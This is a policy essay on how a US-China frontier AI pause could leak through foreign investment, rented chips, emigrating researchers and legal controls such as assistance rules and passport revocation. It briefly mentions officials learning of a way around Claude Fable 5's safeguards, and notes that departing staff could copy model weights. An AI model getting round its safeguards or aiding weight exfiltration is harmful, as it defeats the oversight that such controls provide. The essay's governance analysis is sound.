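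Bloomberg Law's *China to Curb US Investment in Tech Companies After Meta Deal* (2026) describes the restrictions as part of Beijing's response to Meta's purchase of Manus. Chinese regulators wanted to keep Americans from gaining stakes in technology that matters to China's security. The American rule is meant to stop the same investments because Washington does not want to help China develop such technology. The investor and the company both want the deal, but each government thinks the other would gain from it.

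Companies that receive money are easier to control than the people who invest it, because a country has few advanced laboratories and many investors. In a pause, though, only the third country's government could control the companies there, and a government willing to turn away foreign money for frontier AI would have little reason to stay out of the pause.

China would need fewer new laws than the United States. Its general controls already let it refuse an investment in Malaysia or the Emirates. The July regulation also forbids investors to transfer restricted technology indirectly, for instance by moving technical staff abroad or giving technical guidance across the border, according to Mondaq's *China Issues New Outbound Investment Regulation* (2026). China's revised detailed rules took effect on 1 December 2026.

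### Whether the money would be missed

The effect of losing American and Chinese investment would depend mostly on where a third-country laboratory is. The Emirates and Saudi Arabia could pay for a $9 billion cluster from their state funds. South Korea has Samsung, SK Hynix and a government eager to support its own AI companies. British and Israeli start-ups rely more on American venture capital and would probably suffer most.

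Mistral falls between these cases. American venture firms were among its early backers, but when it raised €1.7 billion in September 2025, about three-quarters came from the Dutch company ASML. One funding round doesn't establish a pattern, but it shows that a promising European laboratory can raise a large sum mostly in Europe. If laboratories in the United States and China stopped, investors everywhere would also see a laboratory like Mistral as much more valuable.

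A laboratory can also rent chips, which is far cheaper than buying them. Using 290,000 H100s for 100 days takes about 700 million chip-hours, which would cost between $1.4 billion and $2.1 billion at $2 to $3 an hour, a typical price in 2025. Mistral's 2025 funding round of about $2 billion might have covered this, with little or nothing left for salaries and experiments.

The best argument against investment controls in a pause is that money is no use for training if the laboratory can't get chips. A laboratory that loses American investors can turn to any others who are willing, but nobody can quickly replace TSMC or ASML. The argument is even stronger for chip factories. A rich country could finance one without American help, but could not equip it for advanced chips if the Netherlands, Japan and the United States refused to sell it the machines. A country could not train models in its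 data centres without chips, although having the data centres ready would let it resume faster if the pause collapsed.

Chip controls have less effect on machines that third countries already own, so an investment ban could still help. Without one, a laboratory in Britain might use American money to rent many scattered chips at once. Better software would soon weaken the case for a ban, because a laboratory that needs fewer chips also needs less money. If the computing needed for the run fell threefold a year, renting the chips would cost roughly $150 million to $230 million after two years. If it fell sixtyfold in one year, the cost would drop to about $23 million to $35 million, which a rich individual could pay. An investment ban would therefore be most useful early in a pause, when chip controls also work best.

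Chip controls do not block everything an investor provides, however. Biden's order was partly aimed at the help that comes with American money, such as management advice, introductions to skilled staff and access to other investors, because China already had plenty of money. A new laboratory in a third country might value this help more than the money, particularly if it wanted to hire researchers the pause had left idle. A ban on investment would cut off some of this help, but Americans could still give free advice unless another law stopped them.

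Investment controls might also help the two governments trust each other. Suppose American investors financed a laboratory in Israel while American companies kept the pause at home. Beijing could reasonably suspect that Washington was continuing the race through an ally, even if the laboratory had few chips and American officials knew nothing about it. Washington would suspect the same of a Chinese-funded laboratory in Malaysia. The two governments could reduce this suspicion by requiring their investors to report every large AI investment in a third country and by exchanging the reports. Either government could still hide its own investments, and American investors would object to Chinese officials reading their plans. But neither government would have to stop ordinary investment in AI abroad.

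## Whether researchers would leave, and how much they would take with them

Even with money and chips, a laboratory in a third country would need people who know how to build frontier models, and most of them work in the United States and China. Ball's third question was whether a bilateral pause would force the United States to revoke its researchers' passports. Revoking them would make sense only if many researchers would otherwise leave and their leaving would bring a third country much closer to the frontier. Thousands might emigrate and achieve little without chips, but fifty might also be enough to start a serious competitor.

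### How many people could advance the frontier

Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff. They started with the contributors that six companies named when they described a model:

| Company | Model | Named contributors |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 1.5 | 1,135 |
| Meta | Llama 3 | 559 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 | 470 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3 | 199 |
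| Alibaba | Qwen3 | 177 |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2 | 168 |
| Total | | 2,708 |

Anthropic and xAI publish too little for their staff to be counted this way, so the total of 5,000 includes an estimate for them and for other companies with capable staff. That total is probably too low for 2026, because several of the lists date from 2024 and the companies have hired many people since. Some of Google's contributors already work in London, so they would not have to emigrate to be outside a bilateral pause.

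Far fewer people may be essential. Scher and colleagues put the number in the hundreds, but the only evidence they cite is a 2025 interview with David Luan, then head of Amazon's AGI research lab. Luan thought there were fewer than 150 people he would trust to develop a frontier model with "a giant dollar amount of compute".

Wider definitions give much larger numbers. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, considers tens of thousands a reasonable estimate of how many researchers matter to frontier development. Stanford's AI Index counts 220,520 AI authors and inventors in the United States, 50,460 in India and 48,520 in Germany, according to The Mainstream's *India ranks second in global AI talent pool*. Most of the people counted have never worked on a frontier model. China is not in the top three, which suggests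 that the data cover it poorly.

The Chinese teams show that a strong laboratory needs few people. If 4 per cent of the 5,000 moved to the same country, there would be 200 of them, as many as all the listed contributors to DeepSeek-V3. They would still have to agree to work together and find an employer with enough chips.

### How often AI researchers move

The United States has long gained more AI researchers than it has lost, and it still does, as Fortune (2026) reported. But according to Stanford HAI, the number arriving has fallen by 89 per cent since 2017, and by 80 per cent in the last year alone, so a year earlier arrivals were still at more than half their 2017 level. Part of this sudden fall may be due to gaps in the most recent data.

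Some countries that might host a displaced laboratory are currently losing researchers. ThePrint reported that India had the largest net loss of AI talent of any country in Stanford's data in 2025, more than double Canada's. Germany also had a net loss, though a smaller one. These countries would have many expatriates to invite home if American laboratories stopped work.

The best evidence on who stays comes from Chinese researchers in the United States. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, followed 100 leading Chinese researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019. By 2025, 87 were still at American universities or companies, ten had returned to China and three had gone elsewhere, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*. On average, about 2.3 per cent left each year, while relations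 between the two countries worsened.

At the same rate, about 115 of 5,000 researchers would leave in the first year of a pause. But in a bilateral pause, those who moved between the United States and China would still be covered. Only the three who went elsewhere would count as leakage, and at that rate about 25 of the 5,000 would leave the two countries each year.

These numbers are more useful as a minimum than as a forecast. The researchers stayed while American laboratories offered some of the most advanced work and highest pay in the world. A pause would take away that work and might reduce the pay. Many foreign researchers also hold visas tied to their jobs, so if they were dismissed they would have to find another sponsor or leave. According to KrASIA, 38 per cent of the top AI researchers at American organisations in 2022 had graduated from Chinese universities, so a pause that led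 to large layoffs could itself send many researchers abroad. Companies could avoid this by moving staff to permitted work, as Anthropic did when it transferred engineers to safety and security during its delay.

### What stem cell scientists did after 2001

American stem cell research provides the closest precedent. On 9 August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding for work on human embryonic stem cells to cell lines that already existed. Obtaining these cells usually destroys an embryo. The government was the main funder of basic biomedical research at universities, so many scientists could not use their usual source of money for work on new lines. Roger Pedersen, a noted stem cell scientist in San Francisco, left for Britain at about the same time. He had decided to go before the announcement, but gave political uncertainty as a reason.

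Aaron Levine, then a doctoral student at Princeton, tested whether others were likely to follow. In autumn 2005 he sent a survey to 1,033 American stem cell scientists and received 365 usable answers (Levine 2006, *Policy Considerations for States Supporting Stem Cell Research*). He then put similar questions to 3,751 biomedical researchers in less controversial fields, of whom 1,029 gave usable answers. Among scientists who led their own research, 34 per cent of those in stem cells thought they were likely to leave their institution within three to four years, compared with 21 per cent in the other fields.

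Foreign employers were clearly interested in US stem cell scientists. Levine's article *Research policy and the mobility of US stem cell scientists* (2006), quoted in California Stem Cell Report's *Hard Data* (2006), compares job offers over the previous twelve months. Stem cell research leaders were 1.6 times as likely as those in other fields to have had any offer, and 5.3 times as likely to have had one from abroad. About 12 per cent had offers from both American and foreign institutions.

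Scientists who have an offer or plan to leave may still stay, and those who were thinking of moving may have been more willing to answer the survey. The addresses on published papers show where scientists actually went. Moves abroad by those working on human embryonic stem cells rose in 2003, but the rise soon reversed and was too small to distinguish reliably from the pattern among other life scientists.

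Many scientists continued their work without emigrating. In *Growing Stem Cells*, Furman, Murray and Stern (2012) traced later papers that cited the field's founding work. They compared these papers with those on RNA interference, another new field the policy did not affect, to estimate what would have happened without the policy. American output fell 35 to 40 per cent below the expected level, mostly between 2001 and 2003, and then recovered. Much of the recovery came from researchers at elite universities, who found other funding, and from Americans who worked with partners abroad.

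California also gave scientists somewhere to go within the country. Its voters approved $3 billion for stem cell research in November 2004. In Levine's survey, 34 per cent of the job offers reported by stem cell scientists came from California, compared with 11 per cent of those reported by scientists in other fields. *State stem cell policy and the geographic preferences of scientists* (Levine, 2012) found that supportive state laws strongly predicted where stem cell scientists wanted to work. In the 2005 survey, Levine also asked scientists outside New Jersey how interested they would be in moving there. Their interest averaged 3.0 out of 10 if two state proposals worth $380 million failed and 6.9 if both passed. A third country with enough money might similarly attract AI researchers.

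Bush restricted funding for the research, but scientists could legally continue it with private or state money, except where state law forbade it. Under a national pause, no American state could give researchers a place to continue, as California did, so those determined to do so would have stronger reasons to go abroad. But stem cell scientists largely rejected the reasons for the policy, while more than 1,300 people signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter from laboratory employees. Researchers who share the fears behind a pause are less likely to try to escape it.

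Scher thinks that making frontier research illegal would cut the total effort to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, which he calls an informal and speculative guess. He assumes a broad international agreement that makes the work a crime in every member country, but a limited pause would leave it legal in some places. An engineer who would never join a secret laboratory in Nevada might accept a well-paid job in Paris if the work were legal there. Even so, the stem cell case gives little reason to expect a mass departure, and suggests that many who wanted to continue would first look for a partner abroad.

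### What a departing researcher takes

A researcher who leaves can take a company's secrets, such as its code, its training methods and the results of unpublished experiments. In normal times much of this soon goes out of date. During a pause the frontier at home would not advance, so the secrets would stay valuable until the foreign laboratory had caught up. A departing employee might even copy a model's parameters, or weights, although companies try to prevent this. A model with a trillion parameters stored at one byte each takes up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

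Skill is harder to copy, because an engineer who has run large training jobs may not be able to write down everything she has learned about recognising early signs of failure and judging which fixes are worth trying. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to build a new kind of laser. None succeeded from written instructions alone, and those that succeeded had contact with people who had already built one. AI researchers can share working code, which makes written instructions more useful than they were for lasers, but large training runs still depend on experience that few people have.

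The third thing a researcher may take is the ability to lead a team. Luan's estimate of fewer than 150 people was of those with this ability. A respected leader can also persuade colleagues to follow. When Levine asked stem cell research leaders what would matter most in a move, nearly 37 per cent chose the strength of the new institution's network of collaborators, and 15 per cent chose state funding. The quality of facilities also scored highly. For AI researchers, the facilities that matter are mostly chips, so controls on chips would keep some researchers at home without restricting their travel.

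### How much computing new ideas need

Emigrants with few chips would still be dangerous if they could find much better algorithms. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 improvements used in pretraining two open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the hardware used to develop each from the paper that introduced it. About half needed no more than eight H100 chips. The most important was the Transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models. Its inventors reported using a single machine with eight older chips, whose combined speed was less than a tenth of one H100's.

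A limit on chips alone, even the 16 H100-equivalents that Scher and colleagues propose, would therefore not stop this kind of research. But some ideas need far more hardware. Developing ZeRO, a method for spreading a model's training across many chips, required the equivalent of about 50 H100s, although it used very little total computation.

Barnett's figures are probably too low for frontier work. Papers seldom mention failed experiments, and the first paper on an idea often leaves out the larger tests that later show its value. He also had no data on the methods that companies keep secret. The hardware used to develop these ideas has roughly doubled each year, and if that continues, the typical improvement in 2028 will take about 1,000 H100s. Researchers with few chips might adapt by running smaller experiments and stopping unpromising ones sooner.

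*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to worry less about small groups. An earlier analysis had estimated that better algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues trained small models with and without the main improvements and measured how much more computing the older methods needed to perform equally well. The improvements they tested gave less than a tenfold gain at small scale. They estimate that the total gain, including other improvements from the literature, is less than a hundredfold.

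Most of the missing gain appears only in large models. The Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM, the older design it replaced, at a modest level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a higher level. When Gundlach and colleagues extended these trends to the largest models of 2023, two changes accounted for 88 per cent of the gains they could explain, measured on a logarithmic scale. These were the switch to Transformers and a better rule for dividing computing between model size and training data.

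Their conclusion depends on extrapolating far beyond their largest test model, which had only 29 million parameters. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), the source of the 22,000-fold estimate, had examined a similar effect in data from published models and judged it small.

The results of Barnett and of Gundlach and colleagues are compatible, because one concerns the cost of finding an idea and the other concerns where it pays off. A few researchers invented the Transformer on one machine, but it became much more valuable once companies used it with thousands of chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) illustrates the difference with two formulas for an AI system's capability C, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute:

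C = A × T

C = min(A, T) × T

In the second formula, min(A, T) is the smaller of A and T. Suppose emigrants raise a laboratory's A from 2 to 10. If its T is 2, its capability rises from 4 to 20 under the first formula but stays at 4 under the second, because it lacks the computing power to use the better algorithms. If its T is 10, its capability rises from 20 to 100 under both. The second formula is a deliberately extreme case, but it shows why the same people could matter a great deal to a South Korean laboratory with many chips and very little to a country with hardly any.

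The same paper suggests another explanation for why improvements have favoured large models. Companies kept buying more chips, so their researchers looked for methods that worked well with many of them. Emigrants with few chips would look for different methods. If they found good ones, a small country could gain more from their arrival than Gundlach and colleagues' results imply.

This also affects how quickly a pause would weaken. A gain of at most a hundredfold at small scale over eleven years is only about 1.5-fold a year. At that rate, a training run that first needed 290,000 H100s would still need roughly 130,000 after two years, compared with 32,000 if the requirement fell threefold each year. The true rate for frontier models may well be higher, since the small-scale figure comes from much smaller models.

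### If AI does the research

The value of a departing researcher also depends on how much of the work people still do. In June 2026 Scher wrote that frontier companies were trying to automate the work of their own engineers and researchers, but that people were still important to it. He expected the balance to shift substantially toward AI within several years. By autumn AI was doing useful technical work inside the companies. OpenAI, for example, used it to search for security flaws during its September pause. But this doesn't show what share of frontier research AI could do without people.

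Partial automation could make the best researchers more valuable. Suppose AI takes over 90 per cent of the work on a project and does it ten times as fast. A project that used to take 100 days would then take 19, and the work still done by people would take up ten of them. A laboratory abroad could do without most of the engineers it needs now, but its speed would depend on a few people who can choose good experiments. If exit controls were ever justified at this stage, they would be justified for a few hundred people at most, and thousands of ordinary engineers could leave with less effect than today.

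If research were almost fully automated, weights and chips would matter much more than people. Anyone with a copy of a capable research model could run many instances without needing a visa or a human expert's consent. Scher points out that AI systems are easy to copy and much harder to detect than human researchers, especially if they are small enough to run on consumer hardware. He also notes that close government monitoring of AI systems would raise fewer moral and legal objections than similar monitoring of people.

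Automated research might still be slow without large numbers of chips. According to Scher, experts disagree about how much a shortage of computing for experiments would slow it. Under the second formula above, even suddenly getting much better algorithms would add little until a laboratory had the training compute to use them. This supports Parrack's view that the country with more chips would have the advantage as AI takes over research. It also means that a third country could not make up for a lack of chips with thousands of copied AI researchers.

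Some of this research labour is already abroad in the form of open-weight models. American companies would also keep selling access to their existing models during a pause, unless the law forbade it. A laboratory in a third country could rent those models and use them to train a better one. To prevent this, the companies would have to check how foreign customers were using their models, even if every American researcher stayed at home.

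## Ways to restrict what researchers do abroad

Ball named revoking passports as a way to keep researchers from joining laboratories abroad. At least six milder measures could serve the same purpose, ranging from paying people to stay to requiring them to get approval before they travel. Governments and companies have tried all six on other specialists. The most useful for a pause is probably an assistance rule, which lets engineers travel freely but forbids them to help with a listed activity abroad without a licence.

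### Paying people to stay

When the Soviet Union collapsed, its weapons scientists lost most of their income, and Western governments feared that Iran or North Korea would hire them. In 1992 the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed to set up the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow. From 1994 it paid former weapons scientists to do civilian research, and a sister centre opened in Kyiv. Scientists could refuse the grants or emigrate, so the governments needed only a budget and an agreement with the host country, and no new powers over the scientists.

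Western grants seem to have helped discourage Russian scientists from working in Iran, Iraq, North Korea or Syria. For *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (2005), Deborah Yarsike Ball and Theodore Gerber surveyed 602 Russian physicists, biologists and chemists. About a fifth said they would consider working in one of those countries, but those who had received Western grants were less willing. The grants may not explain the difference, because scientists who won them may have had better prospects at home anyway.

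AI researchers would cost far more per person. At $1 million a year each, the 5,000 technical staff that Scher and colleagues estimate would cost $5 billion a year. That is a little over half the price of the chips for one 10²⁷ FLOP training run, and companies would pay part of it if they moved people to safety work. But a salary will not stop someone from leaving if they are determined to build superintelligence or get a better offer from a Gulf state. Officials may also pay the wrong people. In 2007 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed projects in a similar Energy Department scheme for weapons scientists. It found that more than half of the scientists paid in those projects had never claimed any experience with weapons of mass destruction.

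### Contracts and trade secrets

Noncompete agreements forbid staff to join a competitor for some months after they leave. Google DeepMind has reportedly held staff in Britain to them for up to a year, on full pay. California, where most of the American laboratories are, treats nearly all such agreements as void, even if the employee signed in another state. Congress could override California's law for frontier AI, but a company would still have to sue each person who left, and a company that wanted to move its own work abroad would have no reason to sue.

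Trade-secret law applies in California too. Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a court can order a former employee not to use a secret, but it can't forbid her to take a new job merely because of what she knows. Stealing trade secrets for a foreign government is a crime that carries up to 15 years in prison. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer who had copied confidential files about the company's AI supercomputers while working with Chinese start-ups. Prosecutors could show which files he had taken. An engineer who takes only her experience of running large training jobs leaves no such evidence and has probably broken no law.

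### Export rules on knowledge

American export law covers technical information as well as goods. If a company shows controlled technology to a foreigner in California, the law treats this as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. According to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, defence contractors and chipmakers have handled the rule for decades by writing down who may see what, screening staff, and applying for licences where needed. Each application covers one person and includes a résumé. Some licence exceptions cover nationals of partner countries, but there is no comparable exception for Chinese nationals.

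People who violate export controls can go to prison. In 2009 a court sentenced John Reece Roth, a professor at the University of Tennessee, to four years under the parallel controls on arms exports. He had let a Chinese and an Iranian graduate student work with restricted data from an Air Force drone project.

The export rules also apply to an American who carries controlled technology abroad, but they would currently do little to support a pause because the control lists contain hardly any frontier AI methods. The AI Diffusion Rule had added the weights of some advanced models, but its repeal in November 2026 removed them, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. The government could add weights again and also list secret training methods, but it could do little about published research, which is exempt, or an engineer's general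 skill.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government applied export controls to an AI laboratory's foreign staff. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic on 12 June that it needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. He threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) confirms that the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for every customer.

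The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, issued the order as an "is informed" letter. BIS can use such a letter to tell a single company, in confidence, that it now needs a licence for something. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds: a power to impose interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security, and a regulation on items that might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, although Anthropic argued that the workaround exposed only minor flaws that other public models could also find.

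Foreigners with permanent residence, or green cards, were exempt. They included Andrej Karpathy, a prominent researcher at Anthropic, despite rumours that he could not use the company's models, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Top AI Scientist Locked Out*. Colleagues on work visas lost access to Mythos 5 for two weeks, until a second letter exempted Anthropic's foreign employees, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported. The restrictions on Fable 5 lasted until 30 June, when Lutnick lifted the controls on both models. According to DW, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and deal with them proactively.

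Lawyers disagreed about whether Lutnick had the authority. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found it plausible that he did. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is more doubtful, because customers see only the model's answers, not its weights or code. BIS had also advised three times between 2009 and 2014 that remote access to software is not an export. But the Harvard essay accepts that access to the weights probably counts as releasing technology. The government therefore has a stronger case for restricting the foreign engineers who build the models than for restricting the customers who use them.

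Such an order is a problem for a pause because it gives foreign researchers a reason to leave. In *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, Kahn (2026) quotes Gary Marcus, a critic of the AI industry, who expected the order to send many Chinese-born researchers back to China. The order lasted just over two weeks, which was too short to test his prediction. A lasting version would affect a large part of the workforce. Just Security cites an estimate from 2023 that about 70 per cent of the leading AI researchers in the United States were born or educated abroad, though many of them will have green cards or American passports by now. Administration officials had reportedly considered barring foreign employees from frontier models at every laboratory, and dropped the idea after the industry objected.

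The order also left an obvious gap. R Street's *The Fable Fiasco* points out that an American could still ask the model a question and forward the answer to a foreigner. But the order showed how fast an export control can work, since the letter arrived at 5:21 pm and Anthropic began removing access the same evening. Shapira, in *Why I’m Happy the Government Banned Fable*, took this as evidence that governments can pause AI. That is reasonable for a company with its offices and servers in the United States, but an engineer who has already moved to Paris is much harder to reach.

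### Assistance rules

The oldest American assistance rule, in the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, forbids anyone under American jurisdiction to take part in producing plutonium or enriched uranium abroad without authorisation. It applies "regardless of where the activities take place", according to the Department of Energy's *PART 810 Frequently Asked Questions*. Part 810, the regulation that implements this rule, also covers work on reactors.

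Part 810's rules depend on the country and the kind of nuclear work. An American engineer can help with an ordinary power reactor in France or Japan under a general authorisation, but must report the work. The same work in China needs specific permission, and work on enriching uranium needs it in every country. The Secretary of Energy can grant this permission only with the State Department's agreement and after consulting three other agencies, according to the Department of Energy's *Assistance To Foreign Atomic Energy Activities*. A decision can take more than a year. Anyone who works without the required permission risks ten years in prison, or life if the aim was to give a foreign country an advantage.

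Prosecutors first brought a case under this part of the law in 2016, when they charged Allen Ho, an American nuclear engineer who had recruited experts in the United States to help a Chinese state nuclear company. He pleaded guilty and received two years in prison. So few prosecutions could mean that people obeyed the law or that violations went unnoticed. Most nuclear engineers work for large companies that need the government's goodwill, which makes obedience more likely.

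The October 2022 rule on Chinese chip-making, issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), is a closer model for AI. It requires "U.S. persons" to get a licence to ship items to advanced Chinese chip factories, facilitate such shipments, or service equipment there. As in the investment rule, the term includes green-card holders abroad and anyone physically in the United States. The licence requirement restricts what these people do, so it applies even if the equipment has no American parts. The requirement took effect five days after BIS announced it.

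Companies enforced the rule for the government almost at once. ASML told its American employees to stop serving customers in China. Three American equipment makers, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, withdrew staff from Yangtze Memory, a large Chinese chipmaker. Yangtze Memory reportedly asked Americans in core technical jobs to leave. The Wall Street Journal counted at least 43 American citizens among the senior executives of 16 listed Chinese chip companies, all of whom had to find out whether their jobs were still legal. BIS soon clarified that the rule did not cover clerical work, and a year later it exempted Americans who worked for companies based in allied countries.

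The United States has also punished people for doing skilled computer work in a friendly country. Its arms export rules require a licence to provide "defense services" to foreigners. Three former members of American intelligence or the military worked without a licence as hackers for a company in the United Arab Emirates, and in 2021 they agreed to pay nearly $1.7 million to avoid prosecution. The next year Congress barred some former intelligence officers from working for foreign governments for 30 months after leaving American service.

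### What an AI assistance rule would need

The 2022 rule's wording is too narrow to copy for AI, because AI researchers mostly write code and plan experiments, and seldom ship or service anything. A wider definition in the same regulation covers any "contract, service, or employment" that a person knows may assist a forbidden use. With this wording, an AI rule could forbid Americans to work for or advise a developer that trains models above the pause's limit in a third country. It could still leave them free to teach, to write ordinary software abroad and to work for any company that stays below the limit.

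The existing statute also doesn't clearly cover frontier AI. It lets the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) control what Americans do anywhere in the world only in connection with certain subjects, such as nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and missiles. In December 2022 Congress added work for "specific foreign military, security, or intelligence services", according to BIS's *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls*. In the chip rule, BIS argued that advanced chips could help a country develop weapons of mass destruction. It could argue the same about frontier AI, but a court might not accept that argument for a commercial laboratory in Paris. Congress would do better to add frontier AI to the list when it passes the pause.

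Free speech is a further difficulty. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving training or expert advice to listed terrorist groups, even about lawful activities. The ban did not cover people who spoke independently of those groups. A court might be less willing to allow a similar ban on advising a French company. Even if a court allowed it, a researcher in California could publish a new training method and the French company could read it. Preventing this would require a ban on the research itself.

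If Congress had already given the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) the authority, it could act within days, as it did in 2022. An engineer who wanted an exception would apply through the online system that exporters use and would have to describe exactly what she planned to do, according to BIS's application instructions. Violating the export-control statute is punishable by up to 20 years in prison. Most of the deterrent would probably come from employers, lawyers and investors, who would not want an American on staff if hiring her were a crime.

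An assistance rule also covers remote work, which an exit ban doesn't. An engineer who can't leave San Francisco can still legally advise a laboratory in Paris by video call every day unless a rule prohibits the work itself.

### Where an assistance rule stops working

The biggest gap concerns foreign nationals who leave the United States. An Indian engineer without a green card is a "U.S. person" only while she is in the country. China could bind its own citizens with a similar rule, so a bilateral pause would cover a Chinese engineer who moved from San Francisco to Paris. But Indian, British and French engineers could go home and continue their work. The United States could keep them under the rule by offering them green cards, but only for as long as they kept the cards.

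Americans can escape these restrictions by giving up their citizenship. They must do this in person before an American consular officer abroad, and those with at least $2 million generally owe tax as if they had sold everything they owned the day before. That could be a large bill for a researcher with shares in Anthropic, but some people will pay it. Gerald Yin, who founded AMEC, a leading Chinese maker of chipmaking equipment, was an American citizen when the 2022 rule came out. By 2025 the company listed him as Chinese. A former citizen remains liable for what she did before renouncing, but not for work she does abroad afterwards.

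The third limit is that researchers abroad may be hard to extradite. Most treaties allow extradition only for acts that are crimes in both countries, and a country that had refused to join the pause would be unlikely to make frontier AI work a crime. The United Arab Emirates has no extradition treaty with the United States. An American who broke the rule could therefore live in Paris or Abu Dhabi without being extradited, but might be arrested if she visited home.

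In 1992 the US Treasury warned the chess champion Bobby Fischer that playing a match in Yugoslavia would violate sanctions. He played anyway, won more than $3 million and never returned to the United States. Japan detained him in 2004 for travelling on a revoked passport, and Iceland ended the dispute by making him a citizen. Most engineers have families and property at home and would find it much harder to defy such a warning.

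### Reporting and approving travel

A duty to report travel would be easy to impose on some researchers but would achieve little. Americans with security clearances already have to report private trips abroad or risk losing their clearance, and Congress requires registered sex offenders to give 21 days' notice of foreign travel. An ordinary AI engineer has neither accepted such a duty as part of the job, as clearance holders have, nor been convicted of a crime, so the simplest legal route would be to make reporting a condition of access to a frontier model's weights.

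Airlines already send the US government the names of departing passengers, so requiring researchers to report their travel would add only the purpose of the trip, which they could lie about. Requiring them to report foreign job offers would be more useful. Officials would learn which laboratories were recruiting and could warn engineers that the work needed a licence.

Travel approval goes further, because the person has to wait for an answer. American clearance holders generally need it even for holidays, and China reportedly requires it of some AI researchers. People who leave a cleared job no longer need approval, although they must still keep the secrets. For a pause, the government would have to apply the requirement to people who had resigned, since they are the most likely to go abroad, but it could not threaten to revoke a clearance they no longer hold.

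The United States can also restrict all Americans from using their passports to travel to a particular country. In *Zemel v. Rusk* (1965), the Supreme Court let the State Department refuse to validate passports for Cuba, and since 2017 an American passport has not been valid for North Korea without special permission. This method works for countries that few Americans visit, but restricting travel to France would stop millions of tourists to hold back a few hundred engineers. Travellers can also get around a restriction by flying to a permitted country first and continuing from there.

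### What the Supreme Court allows with passports

Three Supreme Court cases set most of the law on refusing or revoking a passport. In *Kent v. Dulles* (1958), the State Department had refused passports to the artist Rockwell Kent and a psychiatrist, both of whom it suspected of being Communists. The Court held, by five votes to four, that the right to travel is part of the liberty the Fifth Amendment protects. But it decided the case on the narrower ground that Congress had never authorised the department to refuse passports because of a person's beliefs or associations.

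Congress had passed a law of that kind in 1950, making it a crime for members of registered Communist organisations to apply for or use a passport. The Supreme Court struck it down by six votes to three in *Aptheker v. Secretary of State* (1964). The law applied to every member, regardless of what they knew, what they did or where they wanted to go, and the Court thought Congress could have protected national security with a much narrower rule.

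In *Haig v. Agee* (1981), by contrast, the Supreme Court ruled for the government by seven votes to two. Philip Agee, a former CIA officer living in West Germany, was carrying out an announced campaign to expose the agency's officers. The State Department revoked his passport under a regulation that allowed this when a person's activities abroad were likely to cause serious damage to national security or foreign policy. The Court upheld the revocation although no court had convicted Agee of a crime. It found that Congress had accepted the policy by leaving it in place, and that the government could revoke a passport first and hold a hearing promptly afterwards.

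Under these cases, a court would probably strike down a law that revoked the passports of all AI researchers. Such a law would resemble the one in *Aptheker* because it would apply to people by profession, whatever they intended to do. An engineer who had committed no offence and only wanted a holiday in Italy should win easily. The outcome is less certain for one who had accepted a job at a laboratory above the limit. The government would cite *Agee* and argue that her work was likely to damage national security. She would answer that Agee was already doing harm while she had not started, and that a licence rule would restrict her much less.

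Congress can strengthen the government's power to refuse passports without making anyone a criminal. The State Department already refuses passports to parents who owe more than $2,500 in child support and to people with large unpaid tax debts, and appeals courts have upheld the tax rule. These people can usually get their passports back by paying what they owe. An engineer can't give up what she knows, so a fair law would have to give her another way to regain her passport, such as promising not to work on AI above the pause's limit.

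If Congress passed an assistance rule, the government would seldom need to rely on *Agee* to revoke a passport. An engineer who broke the rule would face a criminal charge, and the State Department may revoke the passport of anyone with a federal arrest warrant for a serious crime. The revocation would then be based on something she had done, and a judge would be involved before she lost her passport.

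Revoking an American researcher's passport would not bring her home if the host country let her stay. Agee lost his American passport, but Grenada and then Nicaragua gave him new ones. The United States also can't revoke a foreign engineer's passport, such as an Indian one. American immigration rules do allow officials to stop a foreigner from leaving if an enemy or potential enemy might use his technical knowledge against the United States, but it would be hard to describe France as either.

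### Two engineers with the same job offer

Suppose the United States and China have paused, and a laboratory in Paris that is training above the limit offers jobs to two engineers in San Francisco. One is an American citizen and the other is an Indian citizen on a work visa.

| Situation | American engineer | Indian engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the job under the law of late 2026 | Legal if she reveals no secrets or controlled technology | Legal on the same terms |
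| Works for Paris from San Francisco under an AI assistance rule | Needs a licence | Needs a licence |
| Moves to Paris under that rule | Still needs a licence | Needs no licence |
| Copies the company's model weights before leaving | Probably steals a trade secret | Probably steals a trade secret |
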